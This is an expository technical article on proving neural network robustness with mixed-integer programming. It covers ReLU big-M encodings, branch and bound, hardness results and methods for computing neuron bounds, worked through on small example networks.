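# Verifying neural network robustness with mixed-integer programming: encodings, neuron bounds and early stopping

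## What does it mean to prove a network robust, and what is a mixed-integer program?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in some set. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the label the network gives it. Image classifiers often lack robustness, so a change too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because there are effectively infinitely many inputs, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. One way to rule them out is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient general-purpose solvers exist.

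### The network and the property

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) the neuron then passes on its pre-activation if that is positive and zero if it is not. Written for a whole layer i, with weights W and biases b:

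ẑᵢ = Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ  and  zᵢ = max(0, ẑᵢ)

Here z₀ is the input x and ẑᵢ holds the pre-activations. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label.

Let x⁰ be an input with true label t, and let ε be a distance. The network is robust at x⁰ if the score of t exceeds every other score for every x that differs from x⁰ by at most ε in each coordinate. The largest change to any single coordinate is the distance in the maximum norm. This norm is convenient here because the allowed inputs form a box, which can be described by two linear inequalities per coordinate. For images, two more inequalities per pixel keep its value between black and white.

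*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) called this local robustness because it concerns the surroundings of one input. The paper also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks. Almost all later work concerns the local property, and calling a classifier "verified" usually means that a tool has checked this property separately around each image in a test set.

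### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Checking every input in the box is infeasible even when there are finitely many. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels. If ε is a tenth of the brightness range, each pixel has at least 26 permitted values, so the box contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, searches the box more effectively. It repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves it back into the box whenever it leaves. PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step reduces the error, even though a counterexample exists elsewhere in the box. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how often this happens. For one MNIST classifier and ε = 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples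 for 4.11% of the test images, while the exact share was 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained against larger changes, with ε = 0.4, PGD found them for 39.22%, while the exact share was 48.98%. PGD was most likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the box.

Attacks can do much worse than that. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. One part of their training objective pushed the network towards a wrong label at each chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a large one made the point easy to find. The other part trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find. Attacks presumably miss less in networks trained for ordinary purposes, and the figures from Tjeng and colleagues are a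 better guide to those. But at each of the 206 points, the attacks failed even though a counterexample was known to exist, so failed attacks cannot count as a proof of robustness.

### One number whose sign decides the question

Robustness compares several scores, and a solver works most easily with a single number to minimise. Take one rival class r and append a layer to the network that computes

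y = (score of t) − (score of r)

This layer is linear, with weight +1 on the true label's score and −1 on the rival's. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) add the same kind of layer for any requirement that a weighted sum of the outputs exceed some constant. The sum's weights become the layer's weights, and the constant with its sign reversed becomes the bias. They call the result the canonical form, and y is the canonical output here.

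Whether the property holds now depends on the minimum of y over the box. If the minimum is positive, no allowed input gives the rival the higher score, and the minimum is the margin by which the property holds. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If it is zero, the two scores tie at that input, which Bunel and colleagues count as a violation but Tjeng and colleagues do not. A classifier with ten classes has nine rivals, which a verifier can check separately or, as the next section explains, together.

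Bunel and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −2 to 2. Two hidden neurons have the pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and the output is minus the sum of the two ReLU values. The claim to prove is that this output always exceeds −5. Adding 5 gives the canonical output

y = 5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

which is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. Its minimum is 1, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the claim is true with a margin of 1.

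On either side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, one neuron is on, the other is off, and y is a linear function. Any ReLU network is likewise linear once we fix which neurons are on and which are off. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, in a network with 300 ReLUs.

### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and the search tree

A linear program is the problem of minimizing a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve even large linear programs quickly. In a mixed-integer program (MIP), some of the variables must also be whole numbers. *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, an introduction by Gurobi, whose commercial solver several verifiers use, describes the typical case, in which a variable restricted to 0 or 1 represents a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a warehouse. In verification,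 the variable represents whether a given ReLU is on, and linear constraints, described in the next section, link it to the neuron.

Solvers attack such problems by branch and bound. A small program with no network behind it is enough to show the method:

minimise y = 23 − 16p − 10q − 6r
subject to 5p + 4q + 3r ≤ 8, where p, q and r are each 0 or 1

The solver first drops the requirement that p, q and r be whole numbers and lets them take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program called the LP relaxation. It allows every solution that the original problem allows, so its minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum. Here the relaxation's minimum is y = −0.5, at p = 1, q = ¾, r = 0. The true minimum is therefore at least −0.5, but this point does not solve the original problem, because q must be 0 or 1.

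The solver therefore branches on q. The whole problem is the root node of a tree, and the cases q = 0 and q = 1 are its two children, each with its own relaxation. For q = 0 the relaxation gives p = 1, r = 1 and y = 1. These are whole numbers, so they also solve the original problem. This solution becomes the incumbent, the best solution so far, and the minimum is at most 1. For q = 1 the relaxation gives p = 0.8, r = 0 and y = 0.2. That branch could still contain a solution better than the incumbent, but none with y below 0.2. The best bound is the smallest relaxation value among the current leaves of the tree, which is now 0.2.

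The last split is on p, within the branch q = 1. With p = 1 the constraint fails, since 5 + 4 is already more than 8. With p = 0 the relaxation gives y = 7, which is worse than the incumbent, so the solver discards, or prunes, the case.

| Stage of the search | Best bound | Incumbent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root relaxation solved | −0.5 | none | – |
| After the split on q | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| After the split on p | 1 | 1 | 0 |

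The minimum always lies between the two values. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* describes how the solver prints both as it runs. The solver normally stops when the gap between them is small enough. With three variables, the tree saves almost no work over trying all eight combinations, but with hundreds, pruning one node near the root can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

When the program describes a network, each incumbent is a concrete input together with its y, so an incumbent with negative y is a counterexample. A best bound above zero covers every input in the box and proves the property. (In the table the best bound is above zero one split before the gap closes, a fact that verifiers exploit and that a later section takes up.)

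### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown" for a property. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it returns "holds" only when the property does hold. A complete verifier also never returns "unknown", and it returns "violated" only when the property is false. Branch and bound on an exact encoding is complete, at least in exact arithmetic, because there are finitely many on/off combinations, so the search must end.

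An incomplete verifier uses an approximation that contains all the network's possible outputs and some impossible ones. If it stopped at the root of the tree above, it would have a lower bound of −0.5 and could conclude nothing, although the true minimum is 1. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with the best distance that incomplete methods could guarantee. In the maximum norm, the guaranteed distance was less than half the exact distance.

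However, a complete method is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues stopped their solver after 20 minutes per image, and for one network with only 500 ReLUs they could establish only that between 14.36% and 30.81% of images were vulnerable. An incomplete method designed for that network certified 372 images on which the complete one ran out of time. The field's annual competition awards ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for a timeout or "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, searches by branch and bound and uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks.

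### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No one knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true, and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then test a clause with statements q₁, q₂ and q₃:

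1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so it can output n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT fast. The proof needs care because a network's inputs are real numbers, which need not be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in how the original proof handled this, and a gap in its argument that the problem is no harder than NP. They repaired both and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

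Proving robustness means showing that no counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete. In practice, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof of robustness may have no short form.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any given factor is NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the hardness of exact verification does not depend on implausibly precise weights. He encoded 3-SAT so that the distance between the "safe" and "unsafe" outputs grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. Small random noise on every weight then changes the answer with probability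 at most e^(−m/8).

These theorems all concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, they rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, but they do not determine how long a given trained network will take to verify. Soltanalian says he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Experience so far is mixed. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, and the nested case splits they report were never more than 69 deep. But some of their queries timed out, and the difficulty rose steeply with ε. Proving robustness around one input took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and about four hours for ε = 0.1.

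Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify, either. Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on a network with 107,496 ReLUs and hit the time limit on only 0.31% of the images. They also compared two networks of identical design, with 4,804 ReLUs each, that had been trained differently. One took 3.5 seconds per image on average and had about 121 ReLUs per image that could still be either on or off within the box. The other took 136 seconds and had about 546 such ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange's analysis suggests why that count matters. If the number of ReLUs is capped, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by trying every on/off combination and solving a linear program for each. A ReLU that provably stays on, or off, throughout the box adds no combinations.

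## How is a trained network written as a mixed-integer program?

Most of a network is already in a form that a solver accepts. Linear equations define the pre-activations, and linear inequalities describe the box of allowed inputs. Convolutions, average-pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are also linear, and so is batch normalisation once training has ended, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. Only the ReLUs and any max-pooling units still need to be encoded in a form the solver accepts.

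### One ReLU as four inequalities

Take a single neuron. From here on, z without a hat is its pre-activation and x is the value it passes on, so x = max(z, 0). Suppose we have already proved that l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input, with l negative and u positive. (The next section explains how verifiers find l and u.) The encoding adds a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

x ≥ 0
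x ≥ z
x ≤ u·d
x ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 0, the third inequality becomes x ≤ 0, which together with x ≥ 0 gives x = 0. The inequality x ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, and the last inequality becomes z ≥ l, which is already true. So d = 0 means the neuron is off and z can take any value from l to 0.

If d = 1, the last inequality becomes x ≤ z, which together with x ≥ z gives x = z. The inequality x ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, and the third inequality becomes x ≤ u, which is true anyway. So d = 1 describes a neuron that is on, with any z from 0 to u.

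Every z between l and u therefore has a suitable d, and x always equals max(z, 0). At z = 0 both values of d work, and both give x = 0. The proof by Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, relies on a lemma that d = 1 exactly when z ≥ 0, which fails in this case. The mistake is harmless because only x enters the next layer.

This is called a big-M encoding, after the constant, traditionally written M, that ensures an inequality has no effect when the 0/1 variable switches it off. Here the constants are u and −l, and they must come from valid bounds. If u were too low, the inequality x ≤ u·d would exclude every input that drives the neuron above u, possibly including a counterexample.

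A stable ReLU needs no 0/1 variable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and the equation x = z replaces all four inequalities. If u ≤ 0, it is always off, and x = 0 replaces them. For the classifier of small colour photographs mentioned earlier, which has 107,496 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues proved that an average of 96,122 ReLUs per image were always on and 9,468 were always off, leaving only 1,906 that needed a 0/1 variable.

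### A small network written out in full

The following network, which later sections also use, is the earlier example from Bunel and colleagues with a second hidden layer added. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each between −2 and 2.

s = x₁ + x₂
a = max(s, 0)
b = max(−s, 0)
z = a + b − 3
c = max(z, 0)
y = 2 − c

The output y is already in canonical form. It is positive for every allowed input exactly when c always stays below 2.

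The neurons a and b have the pre-activations s and −s, which both lie between −4 and 4. For the neuron c, whose pre-activation is z, the bounds remain the symbols l and u for now. With d₁, d₂ and d₃ as the 0/1 variables for a, b and c, the complete program is:

minimise y = 2 − c
subject to
−2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2
s = x₁ + x₂
a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ 4d₁, a ≤ s + 4(1 − d₁)
b ≥ 0, b ≥ −s, b ≤ 4d₂, b ≤ −s + 4(1 − d₂)
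z = a + b − 3
c ≥ 0, c ≥ z, c ≤ u·d₃, c ≤ z − l(1 − d₃)
d₁, d₂ and d₃ are each 0 or 1

With three 0/1 variables there are only eight settings, so we can check them all. For any valid l and u, the result is:

| d₁, d₂, d₃ | Values of s that the constraints allow | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 to 4 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −4 to −3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −3 to 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | only 0 | 2 |
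| 0, 0, 0 | only 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | none | – |
| 0, 0, 1 | none | – |

The minimum of y is 1, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds with a margin of 1.

The last two rows show that an arbitrary choice of 0/1 values may match no input. Running the network on any allowed input, however, always gives a feasible solution. Once x₁ and x₂ are fixed, the constraints determine every other variable, except for a 0/1 variable whose neuron receives exactly zero. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, stress that this is unusual, since in many big-M programs it is hard to find even one feasible solution. They therefore suggest finding a good input with a fast method such as gradient descent and letting the solver improve on it.

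### One constant or two

At least five groups published a big-M encoding of ReLU networks in 2017. Cheng and colleagues published theirs in May, and Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) followed in June with *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. Lomuscio and Maganti mention that Katz and colleagues had already encoded individual neurons informally. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, took the encoding from optimisation textbooks, where it was standard. The other two groups were Fischetti and Jo, and Tjeng and colleagues. Fischetti and Jo do not claim that the model is new, because they had learned that another group had independently used a similar one to count a network's linear regions.

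The five versions differ mainly in their constants. Some also reverse the 0/1 variable, so that 1 means "off". This makes no substantive difference, but it can easily confuse readers comparing papers.

| Source | Constants | Meaning of 1 | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | one M per neuron, from interval arithmetic | on | How large a change can a class withstand? |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | one "sufficiently large" M | off | Can the output enter a given region? |
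| Dutta and colleagues | one very large M, or an estimate from the weights and the input box | off | What range of values can the output take? |
| Fischetti and Jo | separate limits above and below zero | off | What is the nearest misclassified image? |
| Tjeng and colleagues | l and u, computed for each image | on | Is there a counterexample, and how near is the nearest? |

An encoding with a single constant M per neuron is called symmetric, because it treats z as if it could lie anywhere between −M and M. The two upper limits on x become

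x ≤ M·d  and  x ≤ z + M(1 − d)

The smallest M that works is max(−l, u). The earlier check of the two cases still holds, because M is at least u and −M is at most l. Cheng and colleagues also list z ≤ M·d and z ≥ −M(1 − d), but both are redundant. The first follows from z ≤ x ≤ M·d, and the second from 0 ≤ x ≤ z + M(1 − d).

For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 10, the asymmetric encoding uses the constants 1 and 10, while the symmetric one uses 10 twice. The two encodings describe the same neuron when d is 0 or 1, but they differ when the solver lets d take fractional values. A later section reports how much time the looser constant adds.

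Fischetti and Jo arrived at the asymmetric form by a different route. They split the pre-activation into a positive part x and a negative part n, so that

z = x − n, with x ≥ 0 and n ≥ 0

This alone does not determine x, because adding the same amount to both parts leaves z unchanged. At least one part has to be zero. Their 0/1 variable enforces this through two if-then rules, which with d = 1 for "on" read: if d = 0 then x ≤ 0, and if d = 1 then n ≤ 0. Modern solvers accept such rules directly under the name of indicator constraints. A solver may also convert them into

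x ≤ M⁺·d  and  n ≤ M⁻(1 − d)

where z never exceeds M⁺ and never falls below −M⁻. Replacing n by x − z, M⁺ by u and M⁻ by −l gives exactly the four inequalities at the start of this section.

Tjeng and colleagues used an existing encoding, and they credit Fischetti and Jo with asymmetric bounds. They improved the constants l and u by computing them separately for each image, over the small box around it. By their account, none of the four earlier verifiers used the box for this purpose. A smaller box gives narrower bounds and more stable ReLUs.

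Tjeng and colleagues also write that the other three groups used M = max(−l, u). This fairly describes the work of Cheng and colleagues, but it credits Lomuscio and Maganti with too much, since they require only that M be large enough and do not derive it from neuron bounds. It also doesn't fit the 2017 paper by Dutta and colleagues, where M represents infinity unless it is estimated from the weights. However, Tjeng and colleagues cite a later version of that work.

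The asymmetric form has since become the usual one. Bunel and colleagues adopted it from Tjeng and colleagues. It is also used outside verification. ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020) build on it in *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* to decide which neurons can be removed from a trained network with little loss of accuracy.

### Max-pooling and several rivals

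A max-pooling unit, common in image classifiers, outputs the largest of several values v₁, …, vₖ. Let m be that output, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be bounds on vᵢ. Tjeng and colleagues give each value a 0/1 variable dᵢ that marks the winner:

d₁ + … + dₖ = 1
m ≥ vᵢ  for every i
m ≤ vᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ)  for every i

Here Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the values other than vᵢ. Exactly one of the dᵢ is 1. For that i, the last line becomes m ≤ vᵢ. Since m is also at least as large as every value, m = vᵢ and vᵢ is the maximum. For any other value vⱼ, the last line becomes m ≤ vⱼ − lⱼ + Uⱼ. This excludes nothing, because vⱼ ≥ lⱼ makes the right-hand side at least Uⱼ, and m = vᵢ is at most Uⱼ because Uⱼ is an upper bound on every value other than vⱼ.

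One can also build the maximum from ReLUs. Liu and colleagues use the identity

max(v₁, v₂) = v₂ + max(0, v₁ − v₂)

A pool of four values then takes three ReLUs: one for each pair and one to compare the two results.

The same device handles a classifier with many classes. The true label t outscores every rival exactly when it outscores the best of them, so the canonical output becomes

y = (score of t) − (largest score among the rivals)

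and a single program covers all nine rivals of a ten-class network. Bunel and colleagues extend this to any combination of linear conditions. If all the conditions must hold, y is the smallest of their margins. If one is enough, y is the largest. A minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed, so max units suffice for both.

Bounds often shorten the list of rivals before the solver starts. Suppose the score of t lies between 4 and 9, that of rival A between −1 and 3, and that of rival B between 2 and 6. We can drop A because its upper bound is below t's lower bound, so it can never outscore t. Only B remains, so y is the score of t minus the score of B, and the maximum needs no 0/1 variable. We can also drop a rival whose upper bound is below another rival's lower bound, since it is never the largest.

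This rule let Tjeng and colleagues drop an average of 6.57 labels for the faster to verify of the two identically designed networks compared earlier, but only 3.14 for the slower one.

Sometimes the ranges of the scores are enough to rule out every other label. Dutta and colleagues let a block of 5 × 10 pixels vary in the corner of a handwritten 5 and computed the range of each of the ten scores with their tool, Sherlock. The score for "5" stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, while no other score could exceed 5.71, so the label cannot change. These ranges took a lot of computation, however, because Sherlock certifies each end of a range with a separate mixed-integer program. For the upper end, it first finds a high output by local search, then uses the solver to look for an input whose output is higher by a small tolerance, and repeats until the solver proves that there is none.

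### A fixed radius or the nearest counterexample

The same encoding works for two versions of the problem. In the fixed-radius version, the user chooses ε, and the solver checks whether the box of that size contains a counterexample. In the minimum-distortion version, the distance is a variable, and the solver finds the distance to the closest counterexample.

For a fixed radius, the verifier can either minimise y, as in the example above, or add the constraint y ≤ 0 and search for any feasible solution. The constraint also allows ties (y = 0), because linear programs cannot express y < 0. With this constraint, finding a feasible solution is no longer easy, because any solution is a counterexample or a tie. A later section compares the two options.

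Lomuscio and Maganti used the feasibility version and proved that a network's output can reach a given region exactly when the program has a solution. In one of their tests, a network balances a pole on a moving cart, and its two outputs rate pushing left and pushing right. They asked whether the network ever fails to rate the right push at least 100 units higher than the left when the cart is near the centre and the pole leans right by 4 to 5 degrees. The solver found the program infeasible, so this never happens under those conditions.

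For the nearest counterexample, let eⱼ be the change to input j. In the maximum norm, the program is

minimise r
subject to −r ≤ eⱼ ≤ r for every j, and y ≤ 0

together with the encoding of the network. To measure distance by the sum of the absolute changes instead, one gives each input its own limit rⱼ and minimises r₁ + r₂ + …. The ordinary Euclidean distance needs a quadratic objective, and thus a solver that can handle one. Tjeng and colleagues note that none of the three adds a 0/1 variable.

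The choice of distance affects what the solver finds. For small digit classifiers, Fischetti and Jo minimised the sum of the pixel changes. They required the network to read each digit as that digit plus five, modulo 10 (a 0 as a 5, a 6 as a 1), with a score at least 20% above any other. The solution often changed only two or three pixels, but by a lot. When they limited each pixel's change to a fifth of the brightness range, more pixels had to change.

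Cheng and colleagues analysed the whole network rather than a single image. They looked for the smallest total change that can push the class of some confidently classified input out of the top classes. The original input is then a variable too, and the program contains the network twice. For a driving controller with 60 inputs and only 70 hidden neurons, solving it took 2,247 seconds with 360-fold parallelisation. They describe the fixed-radius question about a single input as substantially simpler.

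For a single input, an answer to either question helps answer the other. If the nearest counterexample is at distance r, the property holds for every radius below r. Conversely, a verifier that handles only fixed radii can find r to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains r.

The minimum-distortion version makes the constants l and u harder to choose. They must hold for every input the solver may consider, and without a fixed radius there is no small box from which to compute them. In the example network, the output y reaches zero when x₁ + x₂ is 5 or −5. The nearest such points to (0, 0) in the maximum norm are (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, −2.5), so the minimum distortion is 2.5. But the constant 4 in the program above is valid only up to a radius of 2. If we removed the limits on x₁ and x₂ and kept that constant, the constraints on a and b would still confine s to the range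 from −4 to 4. The program would then have no solution with y ≤ 0, and we would wrongly conclude that no counterexample exists at any distance.

The fix is to cap the radius at some R and increase the constants to match, here to 2R. R can be the distance to any counterexample found by an attack, because the nearest one cannot be farther away. With R = 3, the constant is 6 and the solver can find the right answer.

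## How are the bounds on each neuron's input computed?

The program for the example network still needs numerical values for l and u, the limits on the pre-activation z = a + b − 3. Any valid limits give a correct program, but solvers usually finish sooner with narrow ones, as the next section explains. The narrowest valid limits are the true minimum and maximum of z over the box. Finding them deep in a network can be as hard as verification itself, because the canonical output y is also a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Verifiers therefore use limits that are certain to be valid but may be wider than necessary, and their methods differ in how much time they spend narrowing them.

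### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron adds the values v₁, …, vₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ and a bias β, and each vⱼ lies between pⱼ and qⱼ. Let wⱼ⁺ = max(wⱼ, 0) and wⱼ⁻ = min(wⱼ, 0), so that one of the two is the weight and the other is zero. Then

l = β + Σⱼ (wⱼ⁺pⱼ + wⱼ⁻qⱼ)
u = β + Σⱼ (wⱼ⁺qⱼ + wⱼ⁻pⱼ)

The sum is smallest when every value with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every value with a negative weight is at its upper limit. The opposite choice makes it largest. After the ReLU, the neuron's value lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), and these become the limits pⱼ and qⱼ for the next layer.

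Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer when the inputs lie in a box. The coordinates vary independently, so at some corner of the box each one is at the limit that the formula for l requires, and z equals l there. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use only interval arithmetic for this layer. If the inputs lay in a Euclidean ball instead, the formula would usually give bounds that z never reaches, because a point with one coordinate at its limit must have all the others at the centre.

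In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs no longer vary independently, but interval arithmetic uses only the range of each. In the example, the neurons a and b both depend on s. Each lies between 0 and 4, so interval arithmetic gives −3 ≤ z ≤ 5. But z = 5 would require a = b = 4, and therefore both s = 4 and s = −4 for the same input. Since a + b = |s|, the true maximum of z is 1.

These errors compound from layer to layer. Subtracting the two formulas shows that the width u − l is the sum of |wⱼ|(qⱼ − pⱼ), whose terms are never negative and so cannot cancel. With 100 incoming weights of average size 0.1, each range is about ten times as wide as those in the layer before, except where a ReLU cuts off a negative part.

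### From the 0/1 variable to a triangle

A linear program can keep track of how neurons depend on each other, as long as linear constraints describe every ReLU. The big-M encoding almost provides this. Its only obstacle is the 0/1 variable d, so let d take any value between 0 and 1. The two inequalities that contain it are

x ≤ u·d  and  x ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Multiply the left one by −l and the right one by u, which are both positive for an unstable neuron, and add them. The terms with d cancel, leaving (u − l)x ≤ u(z − l), or

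x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Eliminating d does not admit any new points. If d = (z − l)/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1, both original upper limits on x equal the right-hand side of the new inequality, so any x that satisfies the new inequality also satisfies the original two.

Together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so every convex region that contains the graph also contains the triangle. The triangle is therefore the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU between l and u. It is often called the Planet relaxation, after a verifier that Ruediger Ehlers published in 2017. Bunel and colleagues point out that it is tighter than the relaxation in Reluplex, which uses the flat upper bound x ≤ u instead of the sloping one.

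The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where it allows x to be as large as −ul/(u − l) although the neuron's actual output is 0. This error is 1.875 for −3 ≤ z ≤ 5 and 0.75 for −3 ≤ z ≤ 1. Tighter bounds on a neuron therefore also improve the bounds on every neuron that depends on it.

### Two linear programs per neuron

Planet uses this to refine bounds layer by layer, from the input towards the output. Once it has bounds for one layer, it adds that layer's triangles to a linear program that describes all earlier layers. It then minimises and maximises each pre-activation in the next layer, which means solving two linear programs per neuron. These new bounds define the next layer's triangles.

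For the example network, the bounds −4 and 4 on the pre-activations of a and b give

a ≤ (s + 4)/2  and  b ≤ (4 − s)/2

Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so z ≤ 1. The lower limit stays at −3, which z reaches at s = 0. The linear programs therefore find −3 ≤ z ≤ 1, which is the exact range. The relaxation also allows impossible combinations, such as a = b = 2 at s = 0. These don't widen the bounds here, because actual inputs with s = 4 also give a + b = 4, but in deeper networks they usually do.

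Now suppose the bias of neuron c were −5 instead of −3. Interval arithmetic would give −5 ≤ z ≤ 3, so c would be unstable. The linear programs would give −5 ≤ z ≤ −1, which proves that c is always off and needs no 0/1 variable.

The time needed to compute bounds with linear programs (LPs) varies with the circumstances. Bunel and colleagues worked with a convolutional network that had 4,804 ReLUs, and solving one LP for the whole network took more than two seconds. They judged LP bounds on the hidden neurons infeasible for networks with large convolutional layers. Yet Tjeng and colleagues computed such bounds for a network of the same design in 7.66 seconds per image. They needed the bounds only once per image, while Bunel and colleagues wanted to update them in every branch of a search. Each LP that Tjeng and colleagues solved also included only the earlier neurons that feed into the neuron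 being bounded, and in a convolutional layer these cover just a small patch of the image. Tjeng and colleagues also used a smaller ε, 0.1 compared with 0.14 to 0.175.

### One backward pass

Bound propagation needs no LP solver. It places each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the graph, since αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

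To find a lower bound on y, start from y and work back towards the inputs, replacing each neuron by a line that keeps the inequality valid. A neuron with a negative coefficient needs its upper line, and one with a positive coefficient needs its lower line. With the bounds −3 ≤ z ≤ 1, the pass through the example network has these steps:

1. In y = 2 − c, the neuron c has a negative coefficient. Its upper line is c ≤ (z + 3)/4, so y ≥ 2 − (z + 3)/4.
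2. Inserting z = a + b − 3 gives y ≥ 2 − (a + b)/4.
3. Both a and b have negative coefficients. Their upper lines add up to 4, so y ≥ 2 − 4/4 = 1.

This is the true minimum. In this example s cancels in the last step, but normally a linear function of the inputs remains. The interval formulas give its exact minimum over the box.

The bounds on z come from shorter passes that start at z. The upper lines of a and b give z ≤ 1. With slope α for a and α′ for b, the lower bound is z ≥ (α − α′)s − 3. Equal slopes give the exact value −3, but α = 1 and α′ = 0 give z ≥ s − 3, which can be as low as −7, worse than interval arithmetic. A linear program avoids this problem because the triangle has both lower edges, x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z, at the same time. Since both lines follow from the triangle's constraints, no choice of slopes can give tighter bounds than the linear program with the same l and u.

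Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived such a pass from duality in 2018, while looking for a way to train robust networks. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions each give a valid bound on the first program's optimal value. Solving the dual exactly would take as long as solving the original, so Wong and Kolter used a formula that gives one feasible solution. This amounts to setting the lower line's slope to α = u/(u − l), which makes it parallel to the upper line. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, choose the slope separately for each neuron. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, optimises the slopes.

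All these methods consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform quickly for many neurons at once. But to bound a layer, they need l and u for every earlier layer, so a deep network takes one pass per layer. A poorly chosen slope can also give looser bounds than interval arithmetic, so Bunel and colleagues compute both the interval and Wong–Kolter bounds in their verifier for convolutional networks and keep the tighter of the two.

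### An exact program for each neuron

A verifier can also keep the 0/1 variables of the earlier layers and minimise and maximise each pre-activation with a small mixed-integer program. The bounds are exact if the solver finishes, but in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs in the earlier layers. Cheng et al. and Fischetti and Jo both used this method.

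Tjeng and colleagues point out, though, that the solver doesn't have to finish, because an interrupted run still gives a valid bound. Cheng and colleagues had claimed otherwise. If the solver is maximising z, its upper bound when it stops can serve as u, even if that bound is above the true maximum. The best value of z found so far can't be used as u, because another input may give a higher one.

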